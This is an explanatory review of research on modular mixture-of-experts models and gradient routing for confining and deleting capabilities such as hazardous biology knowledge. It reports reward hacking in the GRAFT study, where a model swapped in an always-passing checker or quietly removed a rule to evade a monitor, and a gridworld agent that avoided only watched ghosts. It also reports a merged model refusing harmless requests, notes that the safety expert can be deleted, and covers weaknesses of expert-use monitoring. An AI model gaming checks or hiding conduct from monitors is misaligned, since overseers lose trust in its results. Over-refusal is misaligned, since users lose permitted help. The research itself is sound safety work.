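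BAR trains each expert beside a frozen anchor, as FlexOlmo does. The anchor is the chat model's feed-forward layers, and the new expert starts from the same layers as they were before chat training. Unlike FlexOlmo, BAR unfreezes more of the shared weights at each stage.

| Stage | Training material | Experts | Shared weights that train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Large collections of domain text | Mathematics, code | None |
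| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests with example answers | All four | Embeddings and output layer |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts, rewarded if a program confirms the answer | Mathematics, code | All, including attention |

The researchers adopted this schedule because the FlexOlmo recipe failed during reinforcement learning on mathematics. When they kept the shared weights frozen, the reward did not improve. They argue that pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which feed-forward layers can store, while post-training changes how a model behaves, which may require different attention patterns. To check a calculation, for example, a model has to attend to the right earlier step. This explanation is plausible, but the result only shows that training the expert's own weights was not enough in this setup.

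The reason for unfreezing the embeddings is clearer. Tool use relies on special tokens that mark the parts of a function call, and the original model had never learned what they mean. The expert scored 46.4 on tool use with the embeddings and output layer unfrozen, but only 20.3 with both frozen, barely above the 19.6 of a model without tool training.

### Averaging the shared weights and training the router

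Once shared weights can change, the four training runs end with four different versions of them. BAR merges them by taking the average. If $W_0$ is a shared weight before the runs and $\Delta$ is the change made in each run, the merged weight is

$$W = W_0 + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\Delta_{\text{maths}} + \Delta_{\text{code}} + \Delta_{\text{tools}} + \Delta_{\text{safety}}\right).$$

The tool-use and safety runs leave attention frozen, so the merged model keeps only a quarter of the changes that reinforcement learning on mathematics made to attention. Yet it scores 56.2 on mathematics, slightly more than the separate mathematics expert's 55.8. The changes to attention may have been small to begin with, because the learning rate for reinforcement learning was 1,500 times lower than for mid-training.

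Averaging models fails when their weights have moved far apart. Morrison and colleagues trained separate dense models through all the stages, including mid-training, and averaged all their weights. The averaged model scored 6.5 overall and could do almost nothing. When they left out mid-training, it scored 36.9. BAR avoids the problem because its mid-training changes only the experts, which it keeps separate instead of averaging.

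The last step trains the router while everything else stays frozen. It uses 5% of the fine-tuning examples, drawn from all four domains, so that the router learns to choose between experts that have never trained together. This step takes little compute, but it needs some data from every domain in one place, a requirement FlexOlmo was designed to avoid.

In the main version of BAR, all five experts process every token, and the router sets how much weight each one gets. Using four experts per token lowered the overall score only from 49.1 to 48.2. Using three lowered it to 36.8, and the mathematics score fell to 19.5, below the original chat model's 23.6. Although the experts are trained separately, the merged model works well only when most of them are active, even on a single subject.

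### How BAR compares with retraining

Morrison and colleagues tested the models on 19 benchmarks in seven categories, including knowledge, reasoning and chat. The overall score is the average of the category scores.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Weight averaging after mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |
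| Continued post-training | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Retraining, post-training only | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Full retraining, with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

BAR did better than a model retrained only on the stages after mid-training, but that model lacked the mid-training on mathematics and code that BAR's experts in those subjects had received. Full retraining, the fairer comparison, beat BAR by 1.4 points overall. The two were level on mathematics, but BAR was almost 10 points behind on code. This may be partly because BAR's code expert could not benefit from the mathematics training. The separate mathematics expert scored 22.1 on code, up from the original model's 11.8, although its specialised data were about mathematics. A jointly trained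 model can use that gain throughout its training on code.

BAR is also much larger than the retrained models, so the comparison favours separate training. If its experts are the size of FlexOlmo's, BAR has about 24 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token, compared with 7 billion in the dense models. Branch-Train-MiX has the same number of experts as BAR but no common anchor, and it did better on mathematics and worse on code and knowledge.

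Some existing abilities also declined. The chat score fell from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7 in BAR, while it stayed above 43 in both retrained models. Morrison and colleagues report that adding experts does not degrade earlier domains, but the score on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, fell from 40.0 to 31.6 as they added experts for code, tool use and safety. The mathematics average remained stable because it combines MATH with GSM8K, where the score rose from 75.8 to 80.8.

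### Upgrading one expert at a time

BAR's main advantage is that a developer can replace one expert without retraining the others. When Morrison and colleagues replaced an older code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, the merged model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2. In both cases, no other category lost more than 0.5 points.

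BAR reduces retraining more as the number of domains grows. If a developer adds four domains one at a time and retrains on everything so far at each step, they process 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 domain datasets. With BAR they process four. For ten domains, the figures are 55 and 10. This reduction applies only to changes in the experts, because replacing the anchor means retraining every expert.

Experts trained separately still need data from outside their domains. The researchers fine-tuned each expert once on its domain data alone and once with general instruction data added.

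| Expert | Data | Overall | Chat | Own domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Domain only | 25.8 | 15.7 | 33.6 |
| Mathematics | Domain and general | 36.8 | 40.9 | 41.9 |
| Code | Domain only | 32.8 | 26.4 | 50.0 |
| Code | Domain and general | 38.5 | 40.1 | 49.3 |
| Tool use | Domain only | 28.2 | 21.9 | 44.9 |
| Tool use | Domain and general | 37.2 | 39.3 | 46.4 |
| Safety | Domain only | 31.9 | 19.8 | 96.9 |
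| Safety | Domain and general | 35.6 | 38.1 | 94.6 |

When trained only on domain data, the mathematics and tool-use experts brought the overall score below the original model's 31.3, even though the frozen anchor still contained everything that model had learned. Adding general data also improved mathematics, because a model has to understand a problem and present its answer properly to get credit. However, each of the four experts has to learn general instruction-following again from the same data. This is a milder form of the fragmentation in DEMix, and BAR reduces the harm by giving every expert a copy of the common material.

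### Does a separate expert protect safety training?

In a standard pipeline, a model learns to refuse harmful requests during supervised fine-tuning and is then trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Refusals are hard to check with a program, so the reinforcement learning stage has no safety examples to maintain them. Morrison and colleagues argue that the effects of safety training therefore weaken, and that BAR prevents this because its safety expert never goes through reinforcement learning. If they are right, specialisation would protect a desirable behaviour from training meant for other purposes.

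The scores support this claim only weakly. BAR scored 94.0 on safety, compared with 92.8 for the model that repeated only post-training and 90.4 for full retraining. Both retrained models went through reinforcement learning, so that alone cannot explain the 2.4-point difference between them. Full retraining also included mid-training, which may have lowered its score. Testing the claim directly would require measuring the same model's safety before and after reinforcement learning.

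The closest evidence comes from the separate mathematics and code experts. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics expert's safety score from 72.7 to 75.4 and lowered the code expert's from 77.3 to 75.3. Neither expert had trained on the specialised safety data, so their scores had less room to fall than a fully trained assistant's would. Still, the results don't suggest that reinforcement learning on these subjects consistently reduces safety.

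BAR was better at refusing harmful requests than the model that repeated only post-training, but it also refused many more harmless ones. The average does not show this difference because it combines one test of whether the model answers harmless requests with four others. BAR scored 88.0 on that test and the retrained model 98.8. On the other four, BAR averaged 95.5 and the retrained model 91.4.

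This pattern has at least two possible explanations. Later reinforcement learning may have made the retrained model less likely to refuse any request, harmful or harmless, as would follow from Morrison and colleagues' argument. Or training on safety together with the other subjects may have taught it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The separate safety expert scored 88.4 on harmless requests before the merge, so merging did not cause its excessive caution.

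The isolation is also only partial. The safety expert trained with the original attention layers, but in the merged model it runs with attention weights that include changes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. It shares embeddings and an output layer that all four training runs altered. Upgrading the code expert changes these averaged weights again, so a developer would have to retest safety after every upgrade, even if the safety expert stayed the same. So far the effect has been small. The safety score was 94.6 for the separate expert and 94.0 after merging, and it moved by at most 1.1 points in the two upgrades.

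A separate safety expert is also easier to remove, for the same reason that a dangerous capability in a separate expert is easier to withhold. Before Morrison and colleagues added the safety expert, the merged model scored 74.9 on safety and 62.8 on HarmBench, a test of refusing harmful requests. Adding the expert raised the HarmBench score to 90.0. Anyone with access to the model's weights could delete the expert or set its routing weight to zero, and the model would probably lose little of its ability in mathematics or code.

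## EMO: expert groups formed by document

DEMix, FlexOlmo and BAR all require someone to define domains, such as mathematics or news, and sort the training text into them in advance. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tried to form separable groups of experts without naming any domains. Their model, which Ai2 released in May 2026, relies on documents usually staying on one subject. During training, all the tokens in a document must use experts from the same limited pool, and documents on similar subjects come to share pools. A developer can then run the model on one subject with a small fraction of its experts. It is much less clear whether deleting those experts would remove the subject from the model.

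### One pool for each document

EMO narrows the router's choice before each token picks its $k$ experts. The router calculates the weights $g_i(x_t)$ for every token $t$ in a document of $T$ tokens, averages them, and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages as the pool $D$:

$$D = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t)\right).$$

Experts outside the pool get a weight of zero, and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one:

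$$\hat{g}_i(x_t) = \frac{g_i(x_t)}{\sum_{j \in D} g_j(x_t)} \quad \text{for } i \in D.$$

Each token then uses the $k$ experts with the largest rescaled weights, plus one shared expert.

Suppose a layer has six routed experts, a pool of three, and two active experts per token. The document is "The fever subsided", with one token per word.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Expert 6 |
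|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| fever | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| subsided | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The pool consists of experts 1, 2 and 3. "Fever" still uses experts 1 and 2, and "subsided" still uses 2 and 3. But "The", which would have gone to experts 4 and 5, now uses expert 3 (with a rescaled weight of 0.16/0.30, or 0.53) and expert 1 (0.33). Those two experts therefore learn to handle "the" in medical text, and experts 4 and 5 learn nothing from this document. A group that processes whole documents has to learn whatever those documents require, including grammar, so it can later work without the other experts. The drawback is that several groups learn the same grammar, which is the redundancy that DeepSeekMoE's shared expert was meant to reduce.

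In a smaller training run with the pool size $d$ fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6 on MMLU with 32 experts available, but only 33.6 with all 128. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore draw $d$ at random for each document, anywhere from the number of active experts to the number of routed ones. This raised the score with all 128 experts to 38.1, and the score with 32 rose slightly to 37.0.

Load balancing within a few documents conflicts with the expert pools, and it made training unstable. EMO therefore balances load across many documents, as Qiu and colleagues proposed, so that different documents can use different experts while the overall load stays even.

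### Running one subject on a quarter of the experts

The researchers trained EMO and an ordinary MoE with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens, then ran a final phase of 50 billion tokens. Both models have 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active per token, and each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert. To test a model on a subject such as physics, they ran sample questions through it, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing weight, kept the highest-ranked and discarded the rest.

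With only 25% of its experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy on average across subjects, and with 12.5% it lost about 3. The ordinary MoE lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively. A 15-point loss takes the ordinary model's MMLU score from 42.4% to about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Neither fine-tuning the reduced model on the subject nor choosing experts with Easy-EP, a more compute-intensive method, restored the ordinary MoE's performance, although Easy-EP helped when the subset was large. With only eight experts per layer, the ordinary MoE responded to a question about how long two friends had slept by printing "2005" repeatedly, while EMO answered it correctly.

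Deleting whole experts is a harsh test for an ordinary MoE because the neurons that matter to a subject are spread over many experts. When Zhou and colleagues instead removed 25% of the neurons, choosing them individually across all experts, six ordinary MoEs retained 91% to 98% of their average performance on a mixture of tasks. This removed much less of each model than the EMO tests did, but it suggests that ordinary MoEs collapse in those tests partly because whole experts are removed instead of individual neurons.

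An existing MoE can also gain some of EMO's separability late in training. Wang, Bhagia and Min took the ordinary MoE after it had trained on a trillion tokens and introduced document pools only in the final phase, about 5% of the total.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | EMO, GSM8K | Pools in final phase only, MMLU | Pools in final phase only, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 12.0 | 42.3 | 13.0 |
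| 64 | 42.5 | 11.0 | 41.3 | 12.8 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 11.7 | 38.8 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 12.2 | 35.4 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 6.9 | 32.1 | 7.3 |

The late version lost 3.5 points on MMLU with 32 experts and 6.9 with 16, roughly a third to a half of what the ordinary MoE lost. This matters because most developers already have a trained model and would not want to train another from scratch.

A single prompt containing a few worked examples was enough to pick a subset of experts that performed about as well as one chosen with the full set of sample questions. Randomly picked subsets quickly fell to chance performance as they shrank, so EMO's results depend on which experts remain.

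Wang, Bhagia and Min excluded the miscellaneous questions labelled "other" in MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, from the averages because these questions do not form a specific domain. In models trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO's subsets did worse on them than smaller models trained from scratch with the same amount of memory, though the subsets matched or beat such models on the named subjects. They regard the failure as further evidence that EMO's groups hold localised abilities. That seems reasonable, but it also means that a developer who deploys a subset has to know fairly precisely what users will ask.

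### From word types to subjects

To see what the groups have in common, the researchers took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing weights. A language model then described each cluster. The ordinary MoE's clusters were types of words, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's were subjects, such as health, US politics, and film and music. According to Ai2's announcement, *EMO* (2026), almost every token of a health article would fall into EMO's health cluster. In the ordinary MoE, the cluster with the most tokens from the article was possessives and definite articles, which would also include tokens from any other text that uses "the" and "your".

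Part of this contrast follows from the training method, since EMO forces the tokens of a document to use the same pool of experts. It doesn't force two health articles to share a pool, so comparing documents gives better evidence of subject groups. Wang, Bhagia and Min averaged the routing weights of 20 million web documents within each of 24 human-defined subject categories. In the ordinary MoE, most pairs of categories had a cosine similarity above 0.6 (identical routing would give 1). In EMO, most pairs were below 0.4, and related subjects had more similar routing than unrelated ones.

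The separation was clearest in the later layers, and the early layers of both models showed little of it. EMO also has a cluster that it uses only for the first token of a document, when no context yet indicates the subject. By the second token, the model has usually settled into a routing pattern that often lasts for the rest of the document.

### What the full model loses

The full EMO model scores slightly lower than the ordinary MoE, although Ai2 describes the two as matching in general performance. In the table, "multiple choice" is an average over nine tests, and "generative" is an average over five tests in which the model writes its own answer.

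| Model | Training tokens | Multiple choice | Generative | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MoE | 1T | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO | 1T | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary MoE | 130B | 60.1 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| EMO | 130B | 59.1 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 15.5 | 4.2 |

EMO scores higher on MMLU and lower on everything else in both training runs. Taken alone, the 1.9-point gap on GSM8K could be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points on a test of 1,319 problems. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, especially because the generative gap is 1.8 points in both runs.

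EMO's generative score is 1.8 points below the ordinary MoE's. Going from 130 billion tokens to a trillion, almost three doublings, raised the ordinary MoE's score by 8.7 points, or about 3 points per doubling. At that rate, EMO writes answers about as well as an ordinary MoE trained on two thirds of the data. By this rough estimate from two training runs, the loss from separation is well above zero but far smaller than the loss from fragmentation in DEMix.

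Wang, Bhagia and Min also tested updating one group alone. They fine-tuned a 32-expert subset and put it back into the full model in place of the original experts. The full model improved, but by less than the subset did when it ran alone. This may be because the router could still send tokens to the other 95 routed experts, which had not been fine-tuned. The researchers call the test preliminary and do not report whether the swap harmed performance on other subjects. BAR's developers did measure this when they upgraded an expert.

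### Experts that suffice and experts that are needed

Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest two uses of EMO for safety, neither of which they tested. A developer could switch off the groups associated with gambling or adult content in an application for children, or make biomedical experts available only to some users. A developer could also monitor which groups are active, since the groups correspond to subjects. If a model relied heavily on creative-writing experts to answer a mathematics question, the mismatch might be worth investigating.

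The experiments showed that the model can still answer physics questions with only its physics experts. They did not show that it fails at physics when only those experts are removed, which is what switching off the capability requires. Suppose one group formed on virology papers and another on general medicine, and either can answer 80% of virology questions alone. Keeping only the virology group gives a score of 80%, which makes the capability look isolated, but deleting only that group also gives 80% because the general medicine group remains.

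The failure of random subsets doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that a model with only 16 randomly chosen experts cannot do physics, but a developer who deletes 32 experts leaves 96, including those ranked next for physics.

EMO's training method gives reasons to expect either result. Training draws each document's pool size uniformly from 8 to 127, so for about half of all documents the pool contains more than half of the routed experts. A virology paper can therefore update many experts outside any small virology group. It also updates attention and the shared expert, which stay in the model whichever routed experts the developer deletes. But the pool always includes the experts that the router prefers for that document, so the others never have to learn virology without them. The obvious experiment is to delete a subject's top experts and apply the tests of collateral harm and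 recovery from section 1.

### Deletion tests in other models

Tests of this kind on other MoEs are not encouraging. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied Command A+, an ordinary MoE with 218 billion parameters. For each of six areas (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning), they chose the 16 experts that the area used most disproportionately. Before deleting any experts, they decided that a group would count as separable only if deleting it harmed its own area more than deleting random experts did, and harmed every other area at most a third as much as its own.

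Only the Arabic group clearly met the standard. Deleting it raised loss by 1.80 nats on Arabic and by 0.43 on English, the worst-affected other language. Spanish passed on some test texts and failed on others. Mathematics passed or failed depending on whether the researchers measured loss or correct answers. Deleting the code experts raised the loss on code but did not change the number of programming problems solved, although a test of only 60 problems could miss a small effect. How heavily an area used its experts did not predict how cleanly they could be deleted.

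Redundancy is part of the explanation. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports an experiment on OLMoE that removed seven of a token's eight active experts in one layer at a time. This raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average in the early and middle layers tested, but by 0.431 in the last layer. If a model is barely affected by such removals, it will probably also be little affected by the removal of some of the experts it uses for virology.

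*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests the removal of dangerous knowledge more directly, by building experts specifically for deletion. Its method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer of a trained MoE, copied from the original experts to which hazardous text is most disproportionately routed. In further training, hazardous text can update only the new experts, and general text only the old ones. Extra loss terms steer hazardous tokens towards the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and cleans up the remaining model with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards a random direction.

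The table gives results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, on which guessing gives 25%.

| Treatment | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 82.0 |

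Deletion alone removed about a third of the model's above-chance score on hazardous biology, and only about a sixth in another model, Gemma 4. The new experts held some of the knowledge, since deleting them in a third model lowered the score from 79.4 to 64.3, while deleting the same number of original experts at random left it at 78.9. But most of the knowledge remained in the original experts, attention and other shared weights. Biology and health make up 15% of MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in MMLU score after the full treatment across the three models.

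The fine-tuning used ordinary instruction data without life-science material, yet it brought the score on hazardous biology back up from 32.4 to 63.0. Jin and colleagues emphasise a lower score of 42.8, which they obtained by reattaching the new experts, fine-tuning the whole model and then deleting those experts. The reattached experts absorb many of the updates that would otherwise restore the knowledge elsewhere in the model. This works for a developer who fine-tunes before release, but someone who downloads the public model does not have those experts.

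REX and EMO differ too much for these numbers to apply to both. REX has to move knowledge that is already spread through a model, whereas EMO's groups form while the model first learns the knowledge. But REX also prevents hazardous text from updating the original experts during the move, and EMO has no comparable rule.

### Monitoring by expert use

The monitoring proposal depends on the assumption that heavy use of an expert is evidence of how the model reached its answer. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception in models that process both images and text. In Qwen3-VL, 727 of the 6,144 experts are used almost exclusively for image tokens. They receive 24.8% of the router's choices for images and 0.6% of its choices for text, so anyone looking at the routing would call them vision experts.

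Deleting all 727 experts lowered accuracy on visual tasks by less than one point on average, while deleting random sets of the same size lowered it by 2.4 points on the five main tests. The 727 experts processed informative parts of the images and produced outputs of ordinary size, but the rest of the model did not depend on them. Deleting a different set of 424 experts, which were used for both images and text, lowered accuracy by 31.5 points. Nearly all of that drop came from losing their work on the text of the question and answer, since switching them off only for image tokens lowered accuracy by 1.0 point.

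If EMO behaves similarly, a group of creative-writing experts might be active without influencing a mathematics answer, and a model might use biological knowledge through experts that a monitor is set to link to something else. A monitor could still flag cases for review if expert use reliably correlated with unwanted behaviour, even without a causal link. Such correlations should be easier to find with EMO's subject groups than with groups for prepositions and articles. Researchers would need labelled examples of the behaviour to establish a correlation, and would need to compare the monitor's missed cases and false alarms with those of a monitor that uses only the text.

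## Gradient routing and SGTM: confining a subject to chosen weights

Deleting EMO's virology experts may leave much of the knowledge behind, because nothing confines what the model learns from a virology paper to those experts. Gradient routing controls which weights each training example can update. A developer can use it to collect what a model learns about virology in a small set of weights, then delete those weights after training. The method can work even when the developer has labelled only some of the virology texts, which is its main advantage over leaving virology texts out of the training data.

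### Masks that depend on the example

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, in which the training algorithm works back from the loss to find the gradient for every weight. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient on each connection by a mask value $\alpha$ that depends on the example $z$:

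$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

Here $v$ is any quantity inside the network, the sum runs over the quantities $u$ calculated directly from it, and the tilde marks a masked derivative. A mask value of 1 gives ordinary training, while 0 blocks the example's gradient through that connection. A negative value reverses the sign of that gradient.

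In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the middle layers learn only through the first of the many numbers that represent each token. Raising that number after training made the model write about California. The number was also associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", although the researchers had routed only "California".

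### Unlearning with missing labels

For their main unlearning experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. The forget data were the 20% of stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers and used masks to steer learning from words typical of these stories into the new neurons. They then deleted those neurons and repaired the model by briefly fine-tuning it on 64 other stories.

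They also hid the labels of some forget stories, so each method treated those as ordinary stories. Whenever labels were missing, gradient routing raised the forget loss more than data filtering did, and the loss stayed higher after retraining on 64 forget stories. With complete labels, data filtering was the most resistant to retraining, and gradient routing did no better than the unlearning method RMU once the researchers adjusted for its general damage to the model. Gradient routing also had a higher retain loss, which rose with the amount of data routed.

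A version of DEMix with one expert for forget stories and one for everything else failed as soon as any labels were missing. Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption. Routing the labelled stories creates features for trees in the new neurons. Those neurons also run on unlabelled stories, where they improve the predictions and so reduce the need for other neurons to learn about trees. In DEMix, the forget expert doesn't run on an unlabelled story, so the other expert has to learn about trees itself.

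Absorption could work by shrinking the gradient that reaches the original neurons. If a model gives the correct next word a probability $p$, the gradient on that word's score has size $1 - p$. Suppose the original neurons alone would give "oak" a probability of 2%, and the new neurons raise it to 60%. The gradient then falls from 0.98 to 0.40, so the original neurons learn less from the story.

Cloud and colleagues also tried the method on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, routing 20 words and word fragments such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting the neurons initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text (1.94 nats) than on hazardous biology texts (1.69 nats). After the researchers fine-tuned the model on web text and retrained it on two of the biology texts, the loss was 0.18 nats above its original level on biology and 0.03 nats above it on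 web text. The biology loss was still 0.17 nats higher when they excluded the 20 routed terms from the calculation, so the deletion affected more than the model's ability to predict those terms. It's hard to judge whether 0.18 nats is a large effect, because they report no filtered model of this size for comparison.

### Confining bad behaviour during reinforcement learning

Gradient routing can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a five-by-five grid, where they wanted it to reach a diamond and not a ghost. They could see which one it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell in advance which squares they were watching. Its network had two experts and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the researchers saw the outcome, they updated only the expert assigned to that outcome and trained the gate to choose it. Otherwise, they rewarded the agent for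 reaching either the diamond or the ghost and updated both experts.

After training, they switched off the ghost expert. With 5% of squares under observation, the remaining agent performed about as well as conventionally trained agents with six times as much observation. They penalised another agent for every observed visit to a ghost, and it learned to avoid watched ghosts and visit nearby unwatched ones. Its true score was lowest late in training, so it might have compared better if they had stopped training earlier.

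Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their method, GRAFT, addresses reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. They assume that a monitor catches some kinds of hack and always misses others. GRAFT adds two adapters, called "retain" and "forget", to a frozen model. When the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the forget adapter. Otherwise, it updates both. Training also includes a separate task without hacks, with the forget adapter switched off, so that the retain adapter learns to work alone. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

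In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter model solved number puzzles by returning both a solution and the program that checks it. The monitor could detect only one hack, which was replacing the checking program with one that always passes. Without any countermeasure, the model learned to do this in most attempts. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing the program, but in about 26% of attempts it removed a rule from the program instead, which the monitor could not detect. With GRAFT, the model replaced the program in up to 38% of attempts before the researchers deleted one of its adapters. After the deletion, it used hacks of any kind in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before training. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than the starting model. When the researchers trained the same adapters without routing and deleted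 one, the hack rate was 22%.

Hacks that the monitor misses never became common in this test, so it doesn't show that deleting the adapter removes them. The model already got full reward from the detectable hack, and finding another would not have increased it. The evidence on missed hacks comes from six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model. In some of these tasks, the model used undetectable hacks throughout training, and deleting the adapter nearly eliminated them too. But when the researchers swapped which forms of hack the monitor caught and which it missed in an addition task, the final model hacked about 60% of the time, so what the adapter learns from one form of hack doesn't always carry over to others.

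Ward and colleagues built each adapter from separate neurons because LoRA adapters separated the behaviours less well. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix $W$ produce $W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$, so the gradients for $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are identical. If each adapter could represent any change to the matrix, every unflagged example would therefore train both in the same way.

### SGTM: three kinds of training text

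In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter form of gradient routing called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Before training, they divide every layer into forget weights and retain weights. The forget weights in their main experiments consist of one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of its 2,048 or 4,096 neurons. Training then depends on the label of the text:

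| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | All weights active | Forget weights only |
| Unlabelled | All weights active | Both |
| Labelled as retain data | Forget weights set to zero | Retain weights only |

Texts that a classifier classifies with high confidence are labelled, and the rest stay unlabelled. Training on the texts labelled "retain" teaches the model to work without the forget weights, which the developer permanently sets to zero afterwards.

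SGTM masks the gradients of parameters, whereas Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations. The difference is easiest to see in a feed-forward layer that calculates $h = \sigma(W_1 x)$ and then $y = W_2 h$. The gradients for its two weight matrices are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\, h^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1} = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \odot \sigma'(W_1 x)\right) x^{\top},$$

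where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Masking activations sets $\partial L/\partial h$ to zero for the retain neurons. That protects their input weights in $W_1$, but the gradient for $W_2$ does not contain $\partial L/\partial h$, so a forget text still changes their output weights. Earlier layers also receive their gradients through $\partial L/\partial h$, so the forget weights there learn from an incomplete signal.

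SGTM calculates every gradient in full and discards those for the retain weights just before the update, so the forget weights get the correct gradient and the retain weights don't change. In the biology experiment described below, the model trained with the earlier method finished with losses similar to those of a filtered model only 20% of the way through training.

### Removing Spanish, and measuring leakage

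Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget data. When even a few Spanish stories were left unlabelled, a model trained with only the labelled ones removed still learned a good deal of Spanish. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model's loss on Spanish was almost as high as that of a model trained with perfect filtering. Its English was slightly worse than that of the model trained with 99% of the Spanish removed, and about as good as that model's English had been 80% of the way through training.

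To measure how much Spanish reached the weights that remain after deletion, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This let them convert any forget loss into an equivalent number of Spanish tokens. When they left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but it ended with the forget loss of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000. They call the ratio leakage:

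$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0067.$$

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, since the model learns as usual from every token the filter misses. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled.

The real leakage may be higher than measured. After deletion, a model can give Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which raises the loss even if some knowledge remains. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other Spanish results by training a small adjustment to each token's score, but not in their leakage measurements.

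Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters. The SGTM paper contrasts this with research on data poisoning, in which a roughly constant number of bad examples influences models of any size. If both trends continue, larger models will need increasingly accurate filters, while SGTM will tolerate labelling errors better. However, results from this range are a weak basis for predictions about models thousands of times larger.

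### How strong is the evidence for absorption?

Absorption predicts low leakage, but low leakage doesn't show where the updates go. To examine this, Shilov and colleagues gave a trained SGTM model English and Spanish stories with all masks switched off, and measured the size of each gradient relative to the size of the weights. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the forget weights than in the retain weights, and English stories did the opposite. The forget weights also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English.

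The retain weights, however, received only slightly larger gradients from English than from Spanish. This is hard to reconcile with such low leakage if gradient size determines how much a model learns. The researchers suggest that gradient direction also matters, but they did not measure it. The model had also trained with perfect labels, so the test shows where updates from new Spanish text would go once the separation exists, but not how the separation forms when labels are missing.

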